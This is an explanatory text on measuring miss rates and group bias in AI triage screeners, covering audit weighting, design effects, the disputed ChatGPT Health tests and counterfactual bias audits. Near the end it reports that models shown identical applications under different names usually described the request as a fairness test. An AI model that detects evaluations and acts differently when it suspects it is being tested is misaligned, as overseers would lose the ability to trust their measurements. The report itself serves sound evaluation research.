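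| Cleared messages | Number | Checked | Urgent found | Each one stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 6,000 | 1,000 | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| All others | 83,200 | 2,000 | 0 | 42 | 0 |

The estimated miss rate is again 9%, but Webber's method now gives a range of about 6% to 18%. Over repeated audits, the estimated number of misses would have a standard deviation of about 29, compared with 54 for a simple random sample. The service would have to check about 9,400 messages drawn at random from the whole pile to get a standard deviation of 29.

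Without the weights, the estimated miss rate would be 33%.

The low-scoring messages account for most of the remaining uncertainty. An audit like this has about a one in five chance of finding an urgent message among them, and one such message would raise the estimate from 90 misses to 132. If the audit skipped this group, it could never detect the misses about which the model was most confident. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which presents a refined version of this approach for rare categories, requires every case to have some chance of selection.

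### Correcting for incomplete checking

Sometimes researchers use existing data in which staff checked some cleared cases for their own reasons. Verification bias then inflates the estimated sensitivity, but researchers can often reduce it by weighting. The Begg–Greenes method applies the rate among the checked cases in each group to the unchecked ones, as in the earlier correction for 500 cancer scans. Inverse probability weighting instead weights each checked case by 1 divided by its chance of being checked. If that chance depends only on whether the screener flagged the case, the two methods give the same estimate.

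In *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) apply both to an old study of diaphanography, a breast cancer test that shines light through the breast. Only 88 of the study's 900 patients had a biopsy.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 67 | 37 | 26 | 47 |
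| Normal | 833 | 51 | 7 | 114 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the sensitivity was 26 out of 33, or 79%. Begg–Greenes and inverse weighting both give a corrected sensitivity of 47 out of 161, or 29%. The 95% interval is 13% to 45% with Begg–Greenes and 18% to 55% with inverse weighting.

The true sensitivity may well be higher than 29%, because doctors probably chose to check many of the 51 patients with normal scans because they had a lump or another worrying sign. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a version of Begg–Greenes that also adjusts for the other information that influenced whom doctors checked, provided that information was recorded.

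Researchers can avoid much of this problem by planning which cases to check. *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* followed all 85 children whom the screening marked as at risk and the first 92 of the 205 it marked as low risk, then used the Begg–Greenes correction to account for the other 113. Enrolment order determined which low-risk children were followed, so clinicians' worries about particular children couldn't distort the result. Random selection would have been safer still, because children who enrolled later might have differed.

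Correction also makes the estimate less precise. In one of Arifin and Yusof's simulations, the true sensitivity was 90%, and 80% of positive results but only 40% of negative ones were checked. The uncorrected estimates averaged 95% and the corrected ones 90%. But the corrected estimates varied about 1.5 times as much between samples as they would have if everyone had been checked.

### Variants of the same case

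Researchers often enlarge a small set of test cases by writing several versions of each, as in the disputed tests of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant. A model that misses one version of a case will probably miss the others, so ten versions of one case provide less information than ten different cases. Using several messages from one patient causes the same problem.

The usual correction is the design effect:

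design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of versions per case. The correlation ρ is 0 if results for versions of the same case are no more alike than results for different cases, and 1 if all versions of a case give the same result. Dividing the number of test messages by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent messages that would be about as informative. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

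*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 versions per case, even a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4, so 1,000 test messages provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a correlation of about 0.9. The resulting design effect of about 40 increases the margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

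Correlation between test messages can undermine the rule of three. Suppose a screener misses none of 300 test messages, but they are ten versions each of 30 originals. If the screener always catches or misses all ten versions of an original together, the upper limit for the miss rate is about 10%, not 1%. If the correlation between versions is 0.5, the effective sample size is 55 and the limit is about 5.5%, though this is only a rough approximation. A test without misses provides no way to estimate the correlation, so the safest choice is to count only the originals.

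### Repeated runs

Running the same message several times also produces correlated results. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings. If the correlation between ratings is ρ, any number of repeats is equivalent to at most 1 ÷ ρ independent ratings, which is 2 when ρ is 0.5.

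*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of uncertainty, which are that the model may answer the same case differently next time and that a different set of cases would give a different result. Running each case more times reduces only the first. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Running each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third and running it four times halves it, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) just to make results more stable, because this can change the score itself.

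Miller solves this by averaging the runs for each case first, then calculating the uncertainty from the differences between cases. Suppose the health service runs 100 urgent messages four times each. The screener misses 8 of them every time and another 4 in two of the four runs. The average miss rate is (8 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 100, or 10%, which is the right estimate for a service that runs each message once. The design effect is about 3.6, so the 400 answers carry only as much information as about 111 independent ones. The interval should therefore be close to the 5% to 18% for 10 misses in 100, rather than the 7% to 13% that would result from treating all 400 answers as independent.

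The service should also report that the screener missed 12 of the 100 messages at least once. It could catch the 4 extra messages by screening each message several times and flagging it if any run does, but this would also cause more false alarms.

Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, report miss rates both per answer and per emergency. They ran 25 invented emergencies through six models, three times each. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to recommend immediate emergency care in 5 of its 75 answers (6.7%). Those answers came from 3 different cases, so it missed 12% of the emergencies at least once, with an exact interval of 2.5% to 31%. Four of the other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, missed no emergencies in 75 answers. If those answers covered 75 separate emergencies, the rule of three would put the models' miss rates below 4%, but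 with 25 emergencies the upper limit is about 11%.

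## A disputed miss rate: the tests of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the part of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested it within days and reported in February that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) put the figure in its headline, and *CARE-Bench* repeats it without giving the number of cases. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, the OECD's *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026), stated that use of the tool had led to under-triage of serious emergencies, although every patient in the study was invented.

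In March, a group in Australia argued that the 52% figure came largely from the test's setup. Both groups released their prompts and the models' answers, so anyone can trace the figure back to individual cases.

### The original test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and lab results. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by varying whether the patient was Black or white, was a man or a woman, mentioned friends or relatives playing down the symptoms, and faced an obstacle to getting care. ChatGPT Health answered each variant once, which gave 960 responses.

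In every prompt, the researchers told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. Three of the researchers, all physicians, independently used clinical guidelines to decide which letters were right, and they agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa 0.90). For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

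### Four vignettes about two conditions

Only four of the 60 vignettes had D as the sole right answer. They were two versions of a worsening asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of its 64 responses to these vignettes. The 52% miss rate is therefore an average of 28 misses in 32 responses for the asthma attack (88%) and 5 in 32 for ketoacidosis (16%).

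A different mix of emergencies would have given a different rate. After a reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, the researchers tested four more textbook cases (a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta). ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. The researchers reported these results separately, and OpenAI may have updated the model between the two sets of tests. Adding them to the original 64 responses would give 33 misses in 192, or 17%. Neither this figure nor the original rate estimates how often the product misses emergencies in real use, because the researchers didn't sample the cases from real use.

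The rate also depends on where the physicians drew the line between C and D. For another 24 vignettes, including suspected appendicitis and a blood clot in the leg, the physicians accepted either letter, and ChatGPT Health chose one of the two in 99.5% of its responses. If they had also accepted C for asthma, 28 of the 33 misses would not have counted as misses.

For 33 misses in 64 independent responses, the exact 95% interval would run from 39% to 64%. But the correlation between variants of one vignette was about 0.6, which gives a design effect of about 10. The 64 responses therefore carry about as much information as six independent ones, and the exact 95% interval for three misses in six runs from 12% to 88%. This interval is only rough, because four vignettes are too few to estimate the correlation well.

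### Over-triage and crisis alerts

The study's second headline figure was that ChatGPT Health over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases, or 83 of 128 responses about four patients who could have stayed at home. One of these patients, a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, accounted for 31 of the 83. The rate was 95% when the vignettes gave only symptoms and history, and 34% when they included measurements. Healthcare Brew (2026) points out that over-triage here meant advice such as making a doctor's appointment, which is much less costly than a needless trip to the emergency department.

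The researchers also tested whether ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner when patients described suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes from seven scenarios. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette had no lab results and in none when the researchers added normal results. This is strong evidence that the alerts were unreliable.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes a stronger claim, that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the counts don't support it. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had thought of a method and in 25 of 128 responses to the others, almost the same rate. All 16 came from one scenario, and 23 of the 25 came from another. Ramaswamy and colleagues themselves wrote in their reply to the reviewers that they had found no systematic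 relationship between the alerts and severity.

### Changing the format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only one variant of each vignette, without the remarks from friends or the obstacles to care. A language model rewrote the vignettes as patient messages while keeping every fact, and a physician checked the results and had eight replaced. The researchers then tested both the original and rewritten wordings with each of two answer formats.

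| Wording | Answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, but under-triage of the emergencies tripled between the original format and patient-style messages with free-text answers.

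An earlier experiment by the same group had suggested the opposite. The group wrote its own asthma case and ran it 25 times per model in each of two formats, one requiring the model to choose a letter and the other allowing free text. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, and in every run when they could answer in free text. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The title of the paper's first version stated that format, "not model capability", drives triage failure.

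That result didn't hold for the original vignettes. None of the 12 free-text responses to the patient-style version of the symptoms-only asthma vignette sent the patient straight to the emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed the title and withdrew the general claim that natural conversation corrects triage errors.

The effect of format also differs between models. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, tested smaller open-weight models on the patient-style messages. Free text raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 55% to 72% but lowered the larger Gemma 3 12B's from 82% to 72%. Reassigning the letters to different options raised the small model's accuracy to 70% without free text, so much of its low accuracy came from the order of the options. An operator therefore can't correct a published miss rate for the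 test's format by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

### Turning advice into a letter

Free-text advice has to be translated into an urgency level before misses can be counted. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two of the six tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, as judges. They told the judges to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things got worse.

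Much of the apparent under-triage arose when the judges assigned letters to free-text answers. A typical answer to the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The scale has no level for "today", which falls between D ("now") and C ("within 24–48 hours"). The judges often chose C, and they gave that letter to every free-text answer they scored as under-triage. When the same models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 responses.

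Unlike the other study, *CARE-Bench* counts advice to get same-day care as urgent, so an answer that is a miss in one could be correct in the other.

The judges also disagreed with each other. When the models answered the original wording of the four emergency vignettes in free text, one judge counted 11 of the 24 responses as under-triage (46%) and the other counted 6 (25%). The published miss rate of 35.4% is the average of the two.

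Model labeling is more reliable when the categories are clear. In *CARE-Bench*, two reviewers checked 120 of the labels that GPT-5.5 had assigned to free-text answers. They agreed with 95% and 85% of the labels on the four-level scale, and with 99% and 95% when the labels showed only whether the advice was urgent. Screening evaluations often need only the distinction between urgent and non-urgent advice.

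Asking the model for a time frame also helps. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, asked for one sentence of advice that included when to seek any assessment. A model judge sorted the answers into four levels. Its ratings matched those of human coders 82% of the time, about as often as the two coders' ratings matched each other (83%). The chatbots under-triaged 3.8% of emergencies in free text, compared with 5.5% when they had to choose a level, so free text doesn't have to produce a higher miss rate.

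### What the replication leaves open

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region. Their 17% also isn't directly comparable with the original 52%, because they used one variant of each vignette and the original test used 16. On the four variants they used, ChatGPT Health had made one mistake in the original test.

The table shows how often each vignette led to a recommendation of emergency care when the models had to follow the original format.

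| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, 16 variants | Six other models, one variant, two runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with lab results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |

When they had the measurements, the other models recognised the asthma emergency every time, while ChatGPT Health usually missed it under the same instructions, so the forced letter can't be the whole explanation. A weaker model may be part of the reason, since the study log lists a version of GPT-5-mini as the model behind ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering tool, also did better on these vignettes. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a test in which it under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies and none of those with measurements.

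The main replication left out remarks from friends or relatives, so it may understate how often some models miss emergencies. In a side test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 all 16 variants of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette, half of which included such a remark. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in all eight variants without a remark, but in only one of the eight with a remark.

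The two groups also disagree about the right answer for asthma. Ramaswamy and colleagues base the D label on signs of approaching respiratory failure, including low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide. The symptoms-only version keeps the label but removes those readings, so a model has to infer the danger from 12 hours of wheezing and only partial relief from an inhaler. The physician who reviewed answers for the replication didn't think D was the only defensible choice. That physician and the three who set the original labels were all judging for papers they co-wrote, so an independent panel would be needed to settle the question.

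The same physician rated 20 of 23 sampled free-text answers as safe, but that sample is too small to establish safety. Answers scored as C can give very different advice. "Be seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" may be reasonable for a patient who can test at home. "See a doctor within 24–48 hours" is dangerous advice for someone whose lab results already show ketoacidosis, and ChatGPT Health gave it in 5 of 16 such responses. In some of them, it named the condition correctly but then cited the patient's stable vital signs as reassuring.

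### What OpenAI and the researchers replied

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and said it was still improving the product before a wider release.

The replication partly supports this objection. About 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. A test that ends after one message can't show how the model would respond to the patient's reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest testing models on conversations with scripted patient answers.

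But conversation could also make triage worse, because patients may leave out important details. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji* discusses a randomised trial in which language models were less accurate when members of the public had to supply the information. OpenAI's objection is a good reason to test the product in conversation, but it isn't evidence that the miss rate would be low.

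Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have answered the replication publicly, but their reviewers had raised several of the same points. One suggested letting the model answer freely and mapping the answers to urgency levels afterwards. The researchers replied that a fixed format made scoring reproducible, and confirmed they had tried no other prompts. They added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also agreed with the reviewer that the 960 responses were not 960 independent scenarios.

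The model's stated confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. Among answers to the same vignette, confidence did not predict which were right.

They still argued that 52% was probably a lower bound on the real error rate, since real patients describe their symptoms less clearly. That may be true for asthma and ketoacidosis, but it doesn't follow for emergencies in general, because the product caught every textbook emergency they tried and real patients can answer questions.

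### How to report such a result

Weilnhammer and colleagues show how to report this kind of test. They state that 15 chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 15.9% that allows for the repeated use of the same chatbots and related vignettes. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant.

A similar report on ChatGPT Health would have read: "In January 2026, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency department in 33 of 64 responses to four invented vignettes (52%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 88% after allowing for repeated cases). It did so in 28 of 32 responses about asthma and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis. It had to answer a single message with one of four letters and could not ask questions."

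## Measuring bias between groups

Suppose again that 50 of the health service's 1,000 urgent messages come from patients who write in a second language. If the screener misses 15 of these (30%) and 85 of the other 950 (8.9%), its overall miss rate is 10%, which doesn't show the difference between the two groups.

There are at least two ways to test a screener for bias between groups, and it can pass either test and fail the other. One is to compare its errors on real cases from each group. Another is to change a single detail in a case, such as the patient's name or sex, and count how often the decision changes.

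### Comparing groups on real cases

The first procedure needs labelled messages, like the overall test:

1. Choose the groups before seeing any results, and decide how large a gap in miss rates would be unacceptable.
2. Draw messages from each group at random, taking extra from small groups, and have experts label them without seeing the screener's output.
3. Calculate each group's miss rate and false-alarm rate (the share of negative cases that the screener flags), with intervals for the rates and for the differences between groups.
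4. Check calibration within each group by comparing the scores with the share of messages that are urgent.

Step 4 can reveal errors that don't show up in the overall calibration. In the calibration example, 120 of the 6,000 messages with scores between 0.2 and 0.4 were urgent, so recalibration gave them all a 2% probability of being urgent. Suppose 300 of the 6,000 came from second-language writers, and 15 of those (5%) were urgent, compared with 1.8% of the rest. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the service should flag any message with at least a 4.8% chance of being urgent, but it would clear these 300 because recalibration gave them a probability of only 2%.

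This procedure measures the harm patients face but doesn't show what causes it. Second-language writers might send vaguer messages, or the model might react to their grammar. Training the model on vague messages would help in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

Comparing a screener's error rates between groups can miss bias that the screener shares with the labels. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* cites several studies in which the urgency levels that emergency departments assigned differed by sex, ethnicity, language and insurance. If a service uses such decisions as its reference standard, a screener that repeats the triage staff's mistakes will appear to treat everyone equally.

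### How many cases a comparison needs

If the screener misses 2 of 20 urgent messages from a small group, its measured miss rate is 10%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates p₁ and p₂, using a test that finds a false difference 5% of the time, the service needs roughly this many urgent messages per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

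To detect the difference between miss rates of 5% and 10%, the service needs about 430 urgent messages per group. If 1% of messages are urgent, it has to label about 43,000 random messages from each group to find that many. The second-language writers send only 50 urgent messages a year. Even if the service compares them with all 950 urgent messages from everyone else, it needs about 335 from the second-language writers, which would take almost seven years to collect. Detecting a larger gap, such as 8.9% versus 30%, takes only about 50 urgent messages per group.

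Many studies include too few people in some groups to support useful conclusions about them. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* compares how well language models classified symptoms in different groups, but one of its test sets included only one Asian and two Black participants. The researchers say these numbers are too small for strong conclusions about fairness. A service with similarly small groups should publish the counts and the confidence interval, because reporting only "no significant difference" could suggest that it had shown the model to work equally well for each group.

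### Changing one detail in the same case

The second procedure, a counterfactual test, compares each case with an altered copy of itself:

1. Take real messages and make two versions of each that differ only in the name, sex, dialect or language.
2. Run the two versions in separate sessions.
3. Run identical copies as well, to see how often the decision changes for no reason.
4. Count the changed decisions in each direction.

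*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used this method on 24,024 pairs of invented job applicants. GPT-3.5 advanced only the applicant with a distinctively White name in 953 pairs and only the one with a distinctively Black name in 443. The difference, 510 pairs, is 2.12% of the total. Pairs in which both applicants got the same answer don't show which group the model favored.

Each case serves as its own control, so differences between the groups' real cases can't distort the result. The test doesn't need labels, but without them it can't show which decision was right. If the service runs the test on messages that experts have labelled urgent, every change from flagged to cleared is a miss.

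A test that changes only the name or sex in a message can't detect problems that arise because groups describe their symptoms differently. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* found that the tools under-triaged women whose heart attacks had atypical symptoms. A tool that recognises only crushing chest pain would miss many of these women, but it would pass a sex-swap test because it would also miss a man with the same symptoms.

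Other details can hint at a patient's background. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tests such cues by adding positive or negative versions of the same detail. Dialect is another cue. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English. To test dialect or language, researchers have to rewrite the whole message, so someone fluent in both dialects or languages should check that the medical facts are the same.

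If changing a detail about a patient, such as sex or race, changes a model's decision, that counts as bias only if the detail should not matter. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, assume that sex and race should never change a triage decision, because the US guidelines they used have no separate rules for them. They acknowledge that sex can sometimes justify a different decision. Before testing a model for bias, a service should have clinicians decide which details should matter for each type of case.

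### Why the measures conflict

A service might want the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of flags that are correct (the positive predictive value) to be the same in every group. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this is generally impossible if prevalence differs between groups.

Let p be a group's prevalence and v its positive predictive value. The ratio of false alarms to correct flags is then (1 − v) ÷ v. It also equals (1 − p) × false-alarm rate, divided by p × sensitivity. Setting these equal and rearranging gives

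false-alarm rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (v) and the same miss rate but a different prevalence (p), their false-alarm rates must differ, unless the screener never raises a false alarm or never flags a positive case.

Suppose 1% of group A's messages are urgent and 2% of group B's. The screener has its usual 10% miss rate and 10% false-alarm rate in group A. The table shows the options for group B.

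| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 10% | 8.3% |
| Group B, same error rates as A | 10% | 10% | 15.5% |
| Group B, same miss rate and share of correct flags | 10% | 20% | 8.3% |
| Group B, same false-alarm rate and share of correct flags | 55% | 10% | 8.3% |

Requiring a flag to be equally reliable in both groups, as in the last row, could lead the service to miss more than half of group B's urgent messages. In screening, a miss usually does the most harm, so the service should compare miss rates first, then check that no group has an unreasonable number of false alarms. The share of correct flags can differ between the groups as long as the nurses know that it does.

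Calibration within each group is also worth having, because a score of 5% then means the same thing for everyone. But miss rates can still differ between groups. If one group's urgent messages are vaguer, a calibrated model will score more of them below the threshold.

The service could equalise the miss rates by setting a lower threshold for that group. Two messages equally likely to be urgent could then get different results depending on who sent them. That may be acceptable in a clinic, but US law prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. A screener that handles vague messages better would reduce the misses without separate thresholds.

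### Audits of medical triage

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran one of the largest counterfactual tests of triage. They built short case descriptions from the records of a Boston emergency department, added invented first names, and made 9,346 pairs in which only the patient's sex and name differed. Five models assigned each case one of five urgency levels.

The table shows how often the two versions got different urgency levels, and how many times the woman got the less urgent level for each time the man did. For the last column, the researchers removed the name, sex and age.

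| Model | Changed decisions | Less urgent for the woman, per one for the man | Changed decisions with identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews treated any rate of changed decisions above 5% as a sign that the model was sensitive to sex. The last column suggests that random variation could explain the changes for several models. Without name, sex and age, the two versions of a case should be identical, yet DeepSeek changed its answer about as often between them as between the male and female versions. The researchers repeated identical inputs as a separate check only for Gemini, which changed its answer 0.4% of the time.

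The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias, because random changes should harm men and women equally often. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in about 8% of pairs and the man in about 4%. For chest pain, the woman got the less urgent level 91 times and the man 10 times. With identity removed, the ratio fell to 1.00.

DeepSeek's bias barely showed when Young and Matthews compared outcomes for men and women. They calculated how often patients at each urgency level were later admitted to hospital, and for DeepSeek the rates for men and women differed by at most 1.3 percentage points at any level. A net shift of about 4% of pairs is too small to change those rates much, but it could still delay care for the women affected.

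Telling the models to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 without loss of accuracy, but it raised the share of decisions that changed from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral.

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) found much larger gaps for one complaint. Wong gave three newer models the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only the patient's age and sex. Each model answered each version 30 times. The table shows how often each model recommended the emergency room.

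| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Wong traces the gap to the diagnoses the models suggested. For women, the models often suggested idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mainly affects women of childbearing age, and recommended an ordinary appointment. For men, they more often mentioned a possible tumour and recommended the emergency room. The difference in diagnosis has a medical basis, but Wong argues that the symptoms need urgent investigation either way, since intracranial hypertension can permanently damage sight.

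The 30 answers show precisely how the models respond to this one message, but give almost no information about other complaints. Wong also didn't ask clinicians which answer was right. Many of the "doctor appointment" answers urged prompt assessment, so the gap in actual advice may be smaller than it appears in the table.

The two studies conflict on age. The gap in Wong's study disappears at 65. In Young and Matthews's test, the older Gemini model under-triaged women most at 65 and over, with a ratio of 2.13, and slightly favoured them under 45. Both patterns could be real, since Wong tested a condition that is rare in older women and Young and Matthews mixed eight types of complaint.

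Results from other studies differ on which groups models favour. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended urgent care more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. They also recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often. These errors are mostly over-triage, so a study that counted only misses would not detect most of them.

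*Counterfactual Auditing* tested ten open-weight models by adding one phrase, such as a statement that the family needed an interpreter, to each of 352 children's cases. On average, these phrases changed 16.0% of one small Qwen model's decisions, but 5.3% after the researchers trained it on triage cases. The researchers compared each answer with the answer to the same case without an added phrase, so some of the changes may have come from the presence of extra text rather than from its meaning. Comparing "speaks English" with "needs an interpreter" would separate the two effects.

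### The October 2026 reports on symptom checkers

In October 2026, Yesil reported in *AI Symptom Checkers Show Sex Bias in Emergency Triage* that three popular symptom checkers gave different results for men and women with the same symptoms, and warned that women with heart problems might delay seeking care. The report is based on a small study, *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers* (Khan and Paasche-Orlow, 2026).

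Khan and Paasche-Orlow entered four invented cases into Ada Health, Isabel Healthcare and Docus AI in March 2026, once as "John" and once as "Jane". Some results favoured John and others favoured Jane. For a patient with chest pressure, Isabel ranked a heart attack first for John and third for Jane. Without chest pressure, the rankings were reversed. Yesil's report doesn't mention the results that favoured Jane.

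The clearest difference in advice came from Docus AI, the only one of the three that the researchers describe as producing language-model output. For the patient without chest pressure, it rated the chance of a heart problem as high for John and moderate for Jane. Its output described immediate medical attention as "crucial" for John and prompt evaluation as "important" for Jane. It justified John's rating by describing such symptoms as typical "especially in males" and Jane's by describing them as typical "especially in women".

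Khan and Paasche-Orlow entered each version only once, always with John first, so random variation or the order could explain some of the differences. They call their findings "hypothesis-generating" and ask for larger tests with repeated runs. Their study is a good reason to test these products properly, but it can't show how often any of them gives women worse emergency advice.

### Audits of hiring

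Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on invented applicants for about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5, from 2023, was the only one that favoured White and male names. Of the 13 models released later, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

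Keita and colleagues found the opposite for pay. They gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés in 12 versions each, with the same work history, education and skills. The models played either a regular recruiter or a senior hiring expert and estimated a salary. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male version.

Part of that gap came from the wording, because the male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions used words such as "empathetic", as people often do when describing men and women. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. A model could therefore invite more women to interview and still suggest lower pay for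 them.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias by race, ethnicity or Indian surnames associated with caste. However, when the models compared two résumés, their choice often changed with the order of the résumés.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They varied the names on job applications, credit files and emergency cases, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places in a ranking of four, which was at least comparable to any effect of race.

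A result like this is convincing only if the test could have detected a real bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They measured an added gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero, so their results don't rule out biases that small.

When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally. In 89% of cases, they also described the request as a test of bias or fairness without being given that option. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Auditors testing rankings for bias should therefore mix applicants of different quality and balance the names across quality levels.

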